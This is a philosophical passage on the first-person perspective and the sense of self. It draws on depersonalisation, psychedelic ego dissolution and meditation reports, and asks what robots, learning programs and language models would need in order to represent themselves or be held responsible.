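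Their knowledge of *who* is having the experiences seems less secure. In *Basic Self-Awareness*, Billon reports that people with severe depersonalisation are often reluctant to use the first person, and that some delusional patients refer to themselves only in the third person. One patient, hearing sounds, inferred that he was thinking and therefore existed, but then wondered whether he was really sure he was thinking. These reports fit Guillot's suggestion that first-person knowledge rests on an experience of oneself. They are awkward for Recanati, because patients who reason normally and have the concept "I" should be able to move from "pain" to "I am in pain" by Reflection. He could answer that they do make this move, since they complain about *their* pains, and that they doubt the result only because the pains feel odd.

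It is also unclear whether depersonalisation refutes Kriegel's claim that every conscious experience has for-me-ness. Kriegel could use Guillot's distinction to say that patients remain aware of their pains, but not *as theirs*. He could not then cite these patients as evidence that for-me-ness exists. Howell and Thompson raise this difficulty for his and Zahavi's treatment of pathological cases. Billon suspects that for-me-ness and mineness are the same feature, but he offers Kriegel another reply. Some patients' testimony suggests that their experiences become fainter as mineness fades, so an experience with no mineness might not be conscious. Billon considers the evidence for this limited.

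### Ego dissolution and the words people use for it

*Ego dissolution* is a partial or complete loss of the sense of self, usually under a psychedelic drug. *Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy in Psychiatry*, a clinical review of evidence from 2025 and 2026, describes it as a temporary weakening of the boundary between self and environment. The review associates it with psilocybin doses of 20 milligrams or more. Someone could lose this boundary and still be aware of experiences as their own, so ego dissolution in this sense is compatible with all three accounts.

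The philosophers Chris Letheby and Raphaël Millière make the stronger claim that some people who take another drug, 5-MeO-DMT, have conscious experiences with no sense of self at all. Both cite the writer Michael Pollan, who described his "I" exploding into confetti while his terror continued. He remembered the thought that this might be death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it".

Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, tested this claim by analysing 411 written reports of 5-MeO-DMT experiences for recurring themes. They emphasise that the reports are ambiguous, that the people who wrote them admit words are inadequate, and that the experiences involve strong feelings. They conclude that the reports do not justify claims of total selflessness, and propose instead that a very minimal self-consciousness remains, in which the subject's identity seems unfamiliar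 and underdetermined.

There are many reports, but rereading an ambiguous sentence cannot settle what its writer meant. The analysis therefore supports the negative conclusion better than the positive one. Zahavi has also long argued that every experience has for-me-ness, and researchers who doubt this might interpret the same passages differently.

Part of the disagreement is about words, as Day and Zahavi acknowledge. Millière lists six kinds of self-consciousness, which concern thinking of oneself, one's location, and the ownership and control of one's body and mind. He argues that some experiences on 5-MeO-DMT lack all six. In later work he accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness, but declines to call this self-consciousness. Letheby's disagreement with Day and Zahavi is more substantial, since he thinks for-me-ness itself can disappear.

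Even if for-me-ness always remains, this does not yet support the first account, because self-consciousness can be non-egological, as Day and Zahavi point out. It would be non-egological if its content were O'Conaill's "now it is painful". Day and Zahavi also suggest that the subject's identity seems underdetermined. This fits Sebastián's view better, since he holds that an experience conveys that *I* am in some state without conveying who I am. But he thinks this is true of ordinary experience too, so he needs something else to explain why experience feels so strange on the drug.

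Questionnaires do not resolve the ambiguity. In the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, which Nour and colleagues published in 2016, people rate eight statements from 0 to 100. One is "I lost all sense of ego", but the inventory does not define "ego". Sebastián compares how strongly three of the statements correlated with the condition the inventory measures. The correlations were 0.830 for feeling at one with the universe, 0.897 for the disintegration of one's self or ego, and 0.883 for losing all sense of ego. These are so close that the inventory cannot distinguish a person who seems to merge with the world from one whose experience has no subject.

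Brain imaging has the same limitation. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a scoping review, links ego dissolution with several changes, including weaker connectivity between the parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortices. But the review notes that ego dissolution is subjective and that researchers generally use questionnaires to identify it. If a questionnaire does not distinguish two kinds of experience, imaging results that correlate with its scores will not show which one occurred.

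### Sebastián's defence of perspectival self-consciousness

Sebastián argues that ego dissolution can remove much of a person's self-representation and still leave the perspectival self-consciousness that he finds in every ordinary experience. He distinguishes this self-consciousness, which is a basic form of self-attribution, from people's image of themselves as objects. That image includes a body with boundaries, a location, a past, and control over one's actions. People build it by attributing these features to themselves, so it can lose some and keep others, whereas the basic self-attribution is either present or absent.

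When an experience conflicts with this image, a person may feel that part of them is missing and say that their self has dissolved. But the experience may still convey that *they* are in a state without a body, a past or boundaries. A psilocybin user whom Millière cites wrote, "There existed no one, not even me, just One!" Millière takes this to describe a complete absence of first-person perspective. Sebastián thinks the user felt that the person he took himself to be had merged with his surroundings.

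Sebastián also suspects that expectations influence such reports. Early researchers on mescaline rarely mentioned a loss of self. In the 1960s, Timothy Leary and colleagues based a popular manual for LSD trips on the *Tibetan Book of the Dead* and described ego dissolution as a state with "no sense of self". Anthropologists who study Mesoamerican and South American communities with their own traditions of psychedelic use describe people meeting spirits and gaining power or knowledge from them. As far as Sebastián knows, these studies do not mention ego dissolution.

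Expectations could distort reports in the other direction too, since someone who expects to meet spirits may have a selfless experience and describe only the spirits. There is also a risk that no report could count against Sebastián's view, because he can restate any description of a selfless state as "I was in a selfless state". He shows that perspectival self-consciousness is compatible with the reports, but O'Conaill could explain many of them with a content that includes no self-attribution.

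### Meditation without a centre

Meditators can enter unusual states on request, which makes them easier to study than people who happen to have taken a drug. In a 2013 experiment that Sebastián discusses, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues recorded magnetic activity in the brains of 16 meditators. They asked the meditators to think about what characterised them, then to experience what was happening to them at that moment, and finally to experience what was happening "when you are not in the center". Afterwards the meditators described these experiences in their own words.

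Four of them, the most advanced, reported that their sense of agency or ownership was absent in the third condition. One said that there was an experience but "it had no address" and was not attached to a subject. She then added that it "was not 100%" and that there was no sense of an object "running the show". Her first remark sounds like a description of the selfless inner awareness that Barbieri and Sebastián rule out, but Sebastián takes the addition to mean that she had lost only her image of herself as an object.

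Her qualification makes his reading reasonable, but four people are too few to settle the matter, and the instruction specified the kind of experience to aim for. Sebastián adds that research on meditation has concentrated on Buddhist practices, and Buddhists regard the self as an illusion. Hindu traditions describe their most advanced state as the self's union with the universe or the divine. The two groups may have different experiences or may describe similar experiences in the terms they have learned.

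Practitioners of a Tibetan style of meditation aim for a purer case, in which neither object nor subject remains and awareness is aware only of itself. If anyone reaches this state, inner awareness does not need a subject, which would support a non-egological view and count against both Barbieri and Sebastián. Only a few practitioners in each generation say they have truly reached it, and Sebastián doubts it is possible. He points out that their training already assumes that what all experiences have in common is selfless.

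### Remembering an experience that was nobody's

Anyone who later describes a selfless experience remembers it as their own. But if nothing in the experience involved them, it is unclear how they know they had it.

Indian philosophers debated this difficulty in connection with dreamless sleep. People wake up feeling that they slept peacefully and knew nothing. Advaita Vedanta philosophers argued that people remember this rather than infer it, and that what they remember is a conscious state with no object and no "I". Sebastián quotes Evan Thompson's account of their view, in which the sense of "I" returns on waking and "appropriates" the impression left by the sleep.

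Sebastián thinks his own theory offers a simpler explanation. The sleeper's experience may have conveyed "I am in a state without content". The sleeper can later report "I slept well and knew nothing" because the experience was first-personal from the start. He suggests that some of the supposedly selfless states that meditators report may also involve this minimal self-attribution.

But a memory can be first-personal even if the original experience was not. On Recanati's theory, a memory can keep the content of an earlier experience, so someone could remember "emptiness" and judge "I experienced emptiness", as the ship's officer adds "our" to a compass reading. The theory can then explain Sebastián's evidence without assuming that people attribute the experience to themselves while asleep.

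If a person remembers an experience but not a sense of self, we also can't safely infer that the sense of self was absent, because they may have forgotten it. Studying depersonalisation partly avoids this problem, since many patients describe their condition while they are in it. Billon notes that these patients can also retrieve memories accurately while complaining that memories of their own lives have lost any personal meaning. This suggests that people can know that a past experience was theirs without its *feeling* like theirs.

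To improve the evidence, Sebastián suggests explaining perspectival self-consciousness to participants and then asking directly whether it was missing. Researchers could also test their wording on ordinary experiences, such as watching a gripping film. If people agree that they "lost all sense of ego" during the film, the statement is too broad. Because the basic self-attribution has no degrees, participants who are confident in their answers should choose only the ends of the scale. Researchers could also study meditators who are not Buddhists and drug users who have not been influenced by Western ideas about psychedelics.

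If carefully instructed people from different traditions still reported experiences with no first-person element, this would support Letheby against Sebastián, Barbieri and Kriegel. If nobody did, their universal claims would look stronger, but the experiments could not show which of their accounts of the subject was correct. Sebastián would attribute the result to self-ascription, Barbieri to awareness of the subject and Kriegel to mode. Participants could not decide between these explanations by introspection if, as Kriegel suspects, introspection does not reveal whether a feature belongs to an experience's content or its attitude.

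## What each account requires of an artificial system

Introspection may not show which account is correct, but an engineer building a machine to satisfy one of them would have to choose a design. Each account sets conditions on how a state represents, so the engineer could work out much of the design without knowing whether the machine would be conscious.

Under Kriegel's self-representational theory, a machine needs a state that represents itself, whichever account is right. A second state that represents the first is not enough. The entry "motor fault" in a robot's log does not meet this requirement, because it represents the fault and not itself. An entry that includes the time it was made comes closer, since it represents something about itself.

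Kriegel also requires that the state represent itself non-derivatively. John Searle argued that machines never meet such a requirement, because their states have meaning only through the conscious people who make and use them. Philosophers who explain representation by causes or functions disagree. They hold that a range sensor's signal can represent distance if it varies with distance and the robot succeeds at its tasks by relying on that correlation. A time-stamped entry might then represent itself non-derivatively if the robot uses the stamp, for instance to discard old entries.

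Beyond this shared demand, the accounts require different things:

- If experience represents its subject, the state needs a component that refers to the machine. The component has to follow a rule like the one for "I", because a serial number would leave the machine where Mach was when he saw the shabby man.
- If the subject self-ascribes a property, the state needs no such component, but the machine has to treat the property as its own. A robot might do this by braking when the property is that of being close to an obstacle.
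- If the mode fixes the subject, the machine needs more than one way of representing the same content, and one of these ways has to tie the content to the machine itself.
- If the circumstance fixes the subject, the machine needs nothing more. The state concerns the machine because it occurs there.

### A robot that has to brake

Suppose a warehouse robot, number 7, is at (2.0, 3.0) on a floor plan marked in metres and is moving along the x-axis. An obstacle stands at (2.4, 3.0). The robot must brake for anything less than half a metre in front of it.

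Its designers could give it a map with an entry for every obstacle and every robot, including robot 7. The robot would find the gap by subtracting its own position from that of the obstacle:

$$(2.4,\ 3.0) - (2.0,\ 3.0) = (0.4,\ 0).$$

Because the robot faces along the x-axis, the obstacle is 0.4 metres ahead and the robot brakes. If it faced along the y-axis, the same obstacle would be 0.4 metres to its right, and it could keep going. So the map must record the robot's heading as well as its position.

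The designers could instead have the robot store what its range sensor detects as "obstacle 0.4 m ahead", with no coordinates and no symbol for a robot. Or they could wire the sensor to the brake so that any echo from within half a metre stops the wheels, without storing anything.

All three designs stop the robot in time, but they suit different tasks. After rolling forward 0.1 metres, a robot with a map has to correct only its recorded position, while a robot that stores distances from itself has to correct its record of every stationary object. The wired robot has nothing to correct, but it cannot plan a route around an obstacle that its sensor no longer detects.

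The storage format does not settle which account is true of the robot, even though the map includes the robot and the other two designs do not. The map has entries for robot 7 and robot 12, and nothing in the entries determines which robot's brake they should control. Robot 7 stops because its program always uses the entry for robot 7 when it controls its wheels. If this is what makes the entry first-personal, the explanation lies in how the robot uses the entry, and Lewis also looked to use for an explanation of self-ascription.

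The record "obstacle 0.4 m ahead" fits every account. Its content could be the property of having an obstacle 0.4 metres ahead, which the robot self-ascribes. It could instead be that there is an obstacle 0.4 metres ahead, in which case the mode or the circumstance determines that this must be true of robot 7's situation. On Esnaola's reading of Perry, the content could include robot 7 even though no part of the record stands for it. The record stored in the robot's memory would be the same in each case.

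Even the wired sensor is hard to classify. Lewis identified beliefs by their causes and effects, and the signal to the brake has one of the causes and one of the effects of a belief that something is close. But such a belief would also combine with other beliefs and desires to produce many kinds of behaviour, whereas the signal only stops the wheels.

### A message from another robot

Now suppose someone removes the obstacle in front of robot 7. Robot 12, which is at (5.0, 1.0) and faces along the y-axis, sends out the message "obstacle 0.4 m ahead".

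The message matches, word for word, the record that robot 7 made earlier. If robot 7 simply copied it into its own store, it would brake on a clear floor. To use the message properly, robot 7 has to represent whose report it is. It can then work out that the obstacle is at

$$(5.0,\ 1.0) + (0,\ 0.4) = (5.0,\ 1.4),$$

which is 3 metres ahead of robot 7 and 1.6 metres to its right.

When all of robot 7's records came from its own sensor, every record was about robot 7, and a label for the robot would have added nothing. Once it receives reports, two records with the same words can be about different robots. People also have to distinguish whom a statement is about, as they do when they hear "I am tired" without concluding that they themselves are tired. Ninan (2009), in *De Se Attitudes*, discusses the problems that such first-person attitudes create for theories of communication.

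Robot 7 can avoid the mistake without labelling its own records. It could label only the reports it receives and treat any unlabelled record as its own, just as Bea could think "Anna is in pain, and no pain". But it does need a symbol for itself when it has to reason about itself as one robot among several. If robot 12 reports that robot 7 is blocking the loading bay, robot 7 has to connect "robot 7" with the wheels it controls, or it will wait for another robot to move.

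### A logic of what a robot has to know

Computer scientists noticed early on that robots can act on objects without knowing where those objects are on any map. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque (1990) developed a logic for indexical knowledge, drawing on Perry and especially Lewis. They wanted to correct an earlier theory by Robert Moore, which counted an agent as able to achieve a goal only if it knew, in objective terms, who it was.

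In their logic, sentences are true or false at an *index*, which consists of a possible world $w$, an agent $a$ and a time $t$. These are Lewis's centred worlds. A relation $K$ between indices represents what an agent knows:

$$\big((w,a,t),\,(w',a',t')\big)\in K$$

if and only if, as far as $a$ knows at $t$ in $w$, the actual world may be $w'$, $a$ itself may be $a'$, and the time may be $t'$. An agent that knows everything about its world but not who it is, like one of Lewis's two gods, has several indices open to it that share a world and differ in the agent.

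Lespérance and Levesque applied the logic to an imaginary robot called ROB, which lives on a grid of squares. ROB can move forward one square, turn, pick up or put down an object on its own square, and sense whether its square contains an object and what shape the object has. To be *able* to achieve a goal by an action, ROB must know which action it is and know that performing it will achieve the goal. They then proved several results:

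- If ROB is at a certain position, and knows that there is an object at that position and that its gripper is empty, it may still be unable to get hold of an object by performing the pick-up action. It may not know that the position is its own.
- If ROB knows that there is an object *here* and that its gripper is empty, it is able to do so, even if it has no idea where "here" is on the grid.
- If ROB knows only that there is an object where *ROB* is, it may again be unable to do so, because it may not know that it is ROB.
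- If ROB knows that there is an object one square ahead, it can get hold of one by moving forward and then picking up, again provided that its gripper is empty.

A robot with relative knowledge can still use a map. If ROB's map shows the only object of a certain shape, and ROB is standing on that object's square, it can sense the shape and work out its own position. The logic can express both kinds of knowledge and how they connect. It also has an operator that shifts a sentence to another agent's perspective, so robot 7 could record robot 12's message as "By robot 12: obstacle 0.4 m ahead".

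These theorems describe an idealised robot that moves without obstruction in a world where nothing else acts. They show what the robot has to know, but not how it has to store this knowledge. The logic allows two notations. One can write that *self* is hungry, with a term for the agent, or use a predicate such as THIRSTY, which has no such term and is true at an index whenever the agent of that index is thirsty. Translating between the notations does not change which indices are compatible with what the robot knows. Lesperance and Levesque (1995), in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, later claimed more generally that the knowledge required for action is usually indexical rather than objective, which is also compatible with either notation.

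### "I" as a constant and "now" as a variable

Ismail, in *Now*, agrees that action depends on indexicality but denies that an agent's internal language has to contain indexicals. "I" refers to different people in public speech because different people say it, but in a language that only one agent thinks in, it always refers to that agent. Ismail concludes that this private "I" is an ordinary constant, like a name, that is also "psychologically marked for action".

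Ismail illustrates the marking with Perry's shopper. The agent has a standing instruction to clean up whenever *I* is making a mess. It learns that the author of a certain philosophy paper is making a mess, and does nothing. When it comes to believe that *I* is that author, it infers that *I* is making a mess and cleans up. So the agent has a component that stands for it, as the first account requires. But *I* differs from the agent's other names only because the agent's instructions mention it and its records of its own actions use it.

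Ismail thinks that "now" is different, because one agent thinks at many times. Lespérance and Levesque had suggested keeping a robot's beliefs up to date by using a constant for the present moment and, as time passes, changing only the sentence that equates that constant with "now". Ismail finds it unnatural for an agent to erase a belief with every tick of the clock. He therefore moves "now" out of the agent's language and into a lower layer that handles perception and movement. A variable in that layer always points to the current time, and the agent consults it when deciding what to do.

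The braking robot also has to keep track of time. If it moves at one metre per second, an obstacle that was 0.4 metres ahead is 0.2 metres ahead a fifth of a second later, so a robot that ignored the age of its readings would soon hit something. It could ignore whose readings they were as long as it received only its own. Morgan similarly argues in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* that intentional action depends on thought about the present but not on first-person thought. If he is right, a machine's success in acting is no evidence that it represents itself, though this leaves open what inner awareness requires.

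### Learning to act without names for things

Robots and programs can also refer to other things by their relation to the agent. A *deictic* representation picks out an object as, for example, the-cup-that-I-am-holding, whichever cup that is. Philip Agre and David Chapman brought the word into artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Many researchers expected deictic representation to make learning easier, since a program that has learned what to do with the cup it is holding doesn't have to learn this again for every cup.

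Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, describe a test of this expectation that dates from 2002. A program had to learn, by trial and error, to pick up a green block in a simulated world after removing any blocks on top of it. It received a reward for success, a penalty for impossible actions and a smaller penalty for every other step. Finney and colleagues compared three ways of representing the blocks:

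- In the *full-propositional* version, every block had an arbitrary name. The program could perceive the colour and location of each block and the name of any block beneath it.
- In the *focused* deictic version, the program perceived only the block it was currently focusing on, and whether a single movable marker was on a neighbouring block.
- In the *wide* deictic version, it perceived the colour of the marked block as well, and any markers next to either block.

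The deictic versions looked far more compact. The version with names had roughly 10 billion possible observations in the simpler arrangement of blocks, and about 3 trillion with one more block. The focused deictic version had 512 and the wide one had 4,096, however many blocks there were.

Yet the deictic programs learned less well. With a neural network that estimated the value of each action, they had no advantage in the simpler arrangement, and they fell further behind when there was an extra block. A second method, which built a decision tree from the program's recent history, helped them to learn faster at first. But they never did the task as well as the program that used names and a neural network. (With the decision tree, the program that used names made no progress at all.)

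One cause was that exploration kept moving the program's focus. The result of "pick up" depended on which block was in focus, so a random action could make the program lose its place. Finney and colleagues changed "pick up" to take the top block of whichever stack was in focus, and removed two other actions. The deictic programs then learned about as fast as the full-propositional one in the simpler arrangement and slightly faster in the other. But these changes tailored the actions to the task.

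The deeper cause was that different situations looked the same to the program. Suppose it is focusing on a red block. If its focus has just moved up from the green block, it can determine that the red block is in the way. But if its focus moved from the table to something red, it cannot determine whether this block is on top of the green one. No amount of history removes every such ambiguity. A learner also faces a circular problem, because its past actions become informative only once it acts well, which is what it is trying to learn.

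None of the three programs in this experiment had a symbol for itself, so the experiment did not compare programs that represented themselves with programs that did not. Even the full-propositional program had only an entry for whether "the hand" was holding a block, which was enough because there was only one hand. But the result shows when leaving something out of a representation is a disadvantage. The Z-landers could ignore the place where it was raining because that place never changed. A deictic program's focus moved constantly, and its position affected what the program's actions did, but the program could not observe that position directly.

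Later work on robots has a related limit. *Deictic Image Maps* (2018) represents each movement a robot might make with a small patch of the camera image. The method works poorly when the right movement depends on something outside the patch. The paper suggests adding views of the surroundings at several resolutions but does not test this.

### Robots that learn a model of their own body

A robot's representation of itself can be much more detailed than an entry on a floor plan. In 2025, Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University described robots that learn to simulate their own bodies from short videos of themselves moving. The robots use these simulations to plan movements and detect damage.

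A robot with a detailed self-model like this can still be in Mach's position, with an accurate picture of a body that it doesn't treat as its own. The model represents the robot's body, which seems to be what the first account requires, but video of an identical robot carrying out the same commands could produce the same model. The model is useful to this robot because the robot tests its own motor commands on it before carrying them out. If the robot used the same model to predict what its twin was about to do, the model would then represent the twin.

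### Whether responsibility requires a first-person representation

In 2021, Sebastián argued that first-person representation is the main obstacle to holding artificial systems morally responsible. Philosophers usually say that responsible agents must have enough control over their actions and be aware of certain things about them. Sebastián thinks a machine could in principle meet most of these requirements. A machine can recognize from someone's shouts and waving arms that they are drowning, predict the consequences of different actions, and classify each action as permissible or wrong in the circumstances.

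The difficult requirement is that the agent must be aware of the action as its own. In Sebastián's example, people take a substance that changes the colour of their nose if they have COVID-19. Marta checks her nose in the mirror, is misled by the lighting and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she does not realise that she is the Marta he means, she may believe the neighbour and still not know that *she* is doing something wrong. Sebastián holds that she would then not be responsible for going out while infected. Similarly, Robot 7 might store the sentence "Robot 7 is crushing a parcel" without connecting it with its own wheels.

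Sebastián adapts Lewis's example of the two gods to machines. C3PO names events aloud while R2D2 only beeps, and neither can work out from the objective facts which robot it is. Sebastián thinks that a person with the same information would know at once who they were, because they would also have conscious experience. He allows that something else might provide first-person knowledge, so he does not conclude that such knowledge requires consciousness.

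The obvious candidate is C3PO's own control system. When C3PO sends a command to its loudspeaker, it could store the record "talking", which would be about C3PO because it occurs in C3PO. C3PO could then move from "talking" to "I am talking", as the ship's officer moved from the compass to the log. On the circumstance version of the third account, this may be all that first-person content requires. But someone who thinks responsibility involves being aware of *oneself* as acting will want to know what "I" adds to "talking".

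For Sebastián, the answer therefore depends on a theory of first-person representation that nobody yet has. Some philosophers, including Recanati and Peacocke, appeal to consciousness, which would make it very hard to tell whether a machine qualified. Sebastián prefers to explain basic first-person representation by its role in *self-maintenance*, the way living organisms preserve the conditions they need to survive. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do this too. He also acknowledges that if Cappelen and Dever are right that first-person representation is nothing special, people's reluctance to hold machines responsible may be unjustified.

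### Farina's requirement of a sense of ownership

Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, agrees that responsible agents must be aware of themselves as the ones acting. Her example is Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window. If Eva is not aware that she is the one throwing it, a recording may establish her legal responsibility, but it would be unreasonable to hold her morally responsible. If asked why she threw the ball, she would deny throwing it instead of giving a reason.

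But Farina thinks that answering Sebastián's question requires first asking what a self is. On her view, a system can represent itself in the first person only if it already has a self to represent, so research on responsible machines must address both questions. She adopts the notion of a "minimal self" from the phenomenological tradition, which she describes as a sense of ownership present in experience before any reflection. A minimal self does not require reflective consciousness, but it does require the ability to sense, so she ties the possibility of an artificial self to phenomenal consciousness.

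Farina suggests that living bodies might be one way to give machines a sense of ownership, since people usually associate that sense with having a living body. She mentions two experiments. In 2016, researchers at Harvard built a swimming robotic ray from rat heart tissue and a gold skeleton, and guided it with light. In 2021, another group used frog skin cells to make "xenobots", which swim and work together in swarms, and which Farina describes as able to sense their environment. She leaves open whether any such system has a sense of ownership.

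These examples give little reason to think that living cells supply what a machine lacks. The ray turns towards light because light affects its tissue, much as an obstacle affects the braking robot's sensor. The tissue came from a rat, but that does not show that the ray senses anything *as its own*. Animals that have a sense of ownership have living cells, but so do plants and fungi.

Farina's claim that self-representation presupposes a minimal self can also be disputed. Rosenthal holds that the self a person represents is just the human being, and a robot can likewise be represented whether or not it has any sense of itself. Farina could answer that such a robot would represent itself merely as an object, as Mach did at first. But Lewis's account explains how Mach's later thought differs from his earlier one without assuming that he first *felt* himself to be the shabby man.

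Depersonalisation raises a further problem for Farina. If a patient deliberately broke a window, knowing that they were the one doing it, the lack of a feeling of ownership would not obviously excuse them. She could say that such patients keep some minimal sense of ownership, but she would then need to explain what it is and how to tell whether a machine had it.

### Perspectival information and egocentric maps

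Sebastián has more recently asked what first-person information adds to an egocentric map, a question that also applies to robots. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's summary of his talk, entries in such a map have the form $R(X, A)$, meaning that an object $X$ stands in a relation $R$ to a body part $A$. For example, Robot 7 might record that the obstacle is 0.4 metres in front of its bumper.

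Sebastián claims that perspectival information has five advantages over such entries, which concern action, integration, deliberation, flexibility and responsibility.

The claim about integration is that one subject can bring together states that have no common spatial code. Suppose a robot has a low battery, an obstacle ahead and a promise to deliver a parcel by noon. The obstacle has a direction and a distance from the robot, but the promise does not. Something other than an egocentric map must therefore bring the three together when the robot decides whether to recharge first.

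An engineer would send information about the battery, the obstacle and the promise to one planning program that controls one set of wheels. The program need not represent that all three concern the same robot, because it never receives information about another robot's battery or promises. Sebastián objects that explanations of this kind rely on "brute architectural facts" and "hard-wired rules", which produce only a semblance of first-person deliberation. But human deliberation also depends on architecture. A person's decisions move their own arms because of how their nerves are connected, not because they first work out whose arms they are.

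The objection has more force when the architecture does not settle the question. Suppose one program controls two robots and receives the message that "the robot by the door" must move. It has to find out which of its two bodies that is, but labels for the bodies would be enough. If the message is instead that "the program that made the promise" is at fault, the program has to recognise that *it* made the promise. A map of its bodies could not provide that information, but Ismail's constant could, provided that the program identified *I* with the program in the message and had instructions about what to do when *I* was at fault.

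This suggests that Sebastián is right that egocentric maps are not enough for a system that has to deal with promises and blame. It is less clear that the missing element is perspectival information in his sense, because a constant that the program connects with its own actions would also be enough. A defender of the first account could say that this constant represents the subject. The last advantage Sebastián claims is that, in responsible action, an agent knows what *it* is doing and not just what something identical to it is doing. If this requires more than the constant, describing what the program can do will not show what else is required.

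### The objection that a thermostat would qualify

The circumstance version requires so little that almost anything seems to meet its condition. When a thermostat registers 16 degrees, its reading is about its own room, as the wall thermometer's was. But the thermostat also switches on the heating in response, so it is more than a gauge.

Unlike the thermostat's reading, which concerns the room, an ache concerns the person who has it. But some devices also have states that concern the devices themselves. Many motors contain a switch that cuts the power when the motor gets too hot. The switch's tripped state is accurate only if *that* motor is too hot. No part of this state stands for the motor, and it protects the motor from harm. If this is all it takes for a state to concern a subject in the way Anna's ache concerns Anna, then the account leaves out whatever makes Anna a subject. Guillot's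 complaint that relativist theories rely on an ambiguous notion of a "centre" applies here, since the motor is a centre only in the thin sense.

A defender of the circumstance version can accept that the motor switch has a centre in this sense and deny that this is absurd. The circumstance is meant only to explain *whom* inner awareness concerns, and the switch has no inner awareness. On a self-representational theory, it has none because its state does not represent itself. An account of the subject that simple systems satisfy can therefore be acceptable if it is paired with a more demanding theory of consciousness.

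This reply is only as strong as that theory. Suppose a designer gives the motor a memory in which each entry contains a temperature and the time at which the entry itself was made, and the motor uses these times to ignore old entries. If representation is a matter of causes and functions, an entry might now represent itself as well as the motor's temperature, yet few people would conclude that there is something it is like to be the motor. The theorist will say that the entry does not represent itself *essentially*, as "this very state", but it is hard to say what more the motor would have to do with the entry for that to be true. The example threatens the self-representational theory as a whole, and adopting one of the other accounts of the subject would not remove the problem, because a designer could add a component for "I" to each entry almost as easily as a time.

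The defender could also restrict which systems count as subjects. Sebastián's notion of self-maintenance would exclude the thermostat, which maintains the temperature of a room but not itself. It would probably exclude the motor too, since one protective switch does far less than an organism does to stay alive. But then self-maintenance, rather than the circumstance, would explain why Anna is a subject and the motor is not.

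The mode version has a more direct answer, because it requires a system to represent the same content in different ways. The thermostat can only register that the room is at 16 degrees. It cannot remember, imagine or plan for that temperature. A robot could represent content in something like these different ways by marking each record as sensed, remembered or simulated. It would brake in response to "obstacle 0.4 m ahead" if the record was marked "sensed", but not if it was marked "simulated".

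Marks like these distinguish perception from memory, but they do not provide a mode that represents a state as occurring *in me*. People have no contrasting mode that represents a state as occurring in someone else, but robots could have one. Suppose that robots 7 and 12 share their internal signals, so that robot 7 receives the signal "motor fault" in the same form whether the faulty motor is its own or robot 12's. Robot 7 would then need to mark some of these signals as its own.

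If robot 7 marks a fault signal "own", the mark could be called a mode or a component that represents robot 7, depending on what the robot does with it. If the mark only determines which routine receives the signal, so that a fault marked "own" stops the wheels and any other fault does not, it works like a mode. If the robot can also use the mark in reasoning, to count how many robots are faulty or to conclude that at least one is, it works like part of the content. How a system uses a mark is therefore better evidence of whether the mark is a mode or content than the format in which it is stored, though a system could use the same mark in both ways.

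Kriegel cannot give this answer in full. On his view, the mode must be something felt, not a disposition, so a machine could have every routine described here and still lack it. His version of the mode account avoids the thermostat objection, but an engineer could not learn from it how to build a system that would qualify.

### Why a sentence with "I" does not settle the matter

A language model can produce the sentence "I have made a mistake", in which "I" refers to the speaker or writer. This does not show that the model represents itself, as the first account requires, because the sentence is the model's output and the accounts disagree about the state behind it.

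Many states could produce the same words. One robot might have a circuit that plays a recording of "My battery is low" whenever the voltage drops, but no symbol for itself. A second might store only "battery low" and add "my" when it speaks, as the ship's officer did. A third might store a constant for itself and use it in reasoning. Language models also learn from text by people who use "I" about themselves, so a model could learn where the word belongs in a sentence without having a state that represents the model, or one whose content it self-ascribes. Finding out which account a system satisfies would require examining the states that produce the sentence and what else the system does with them.
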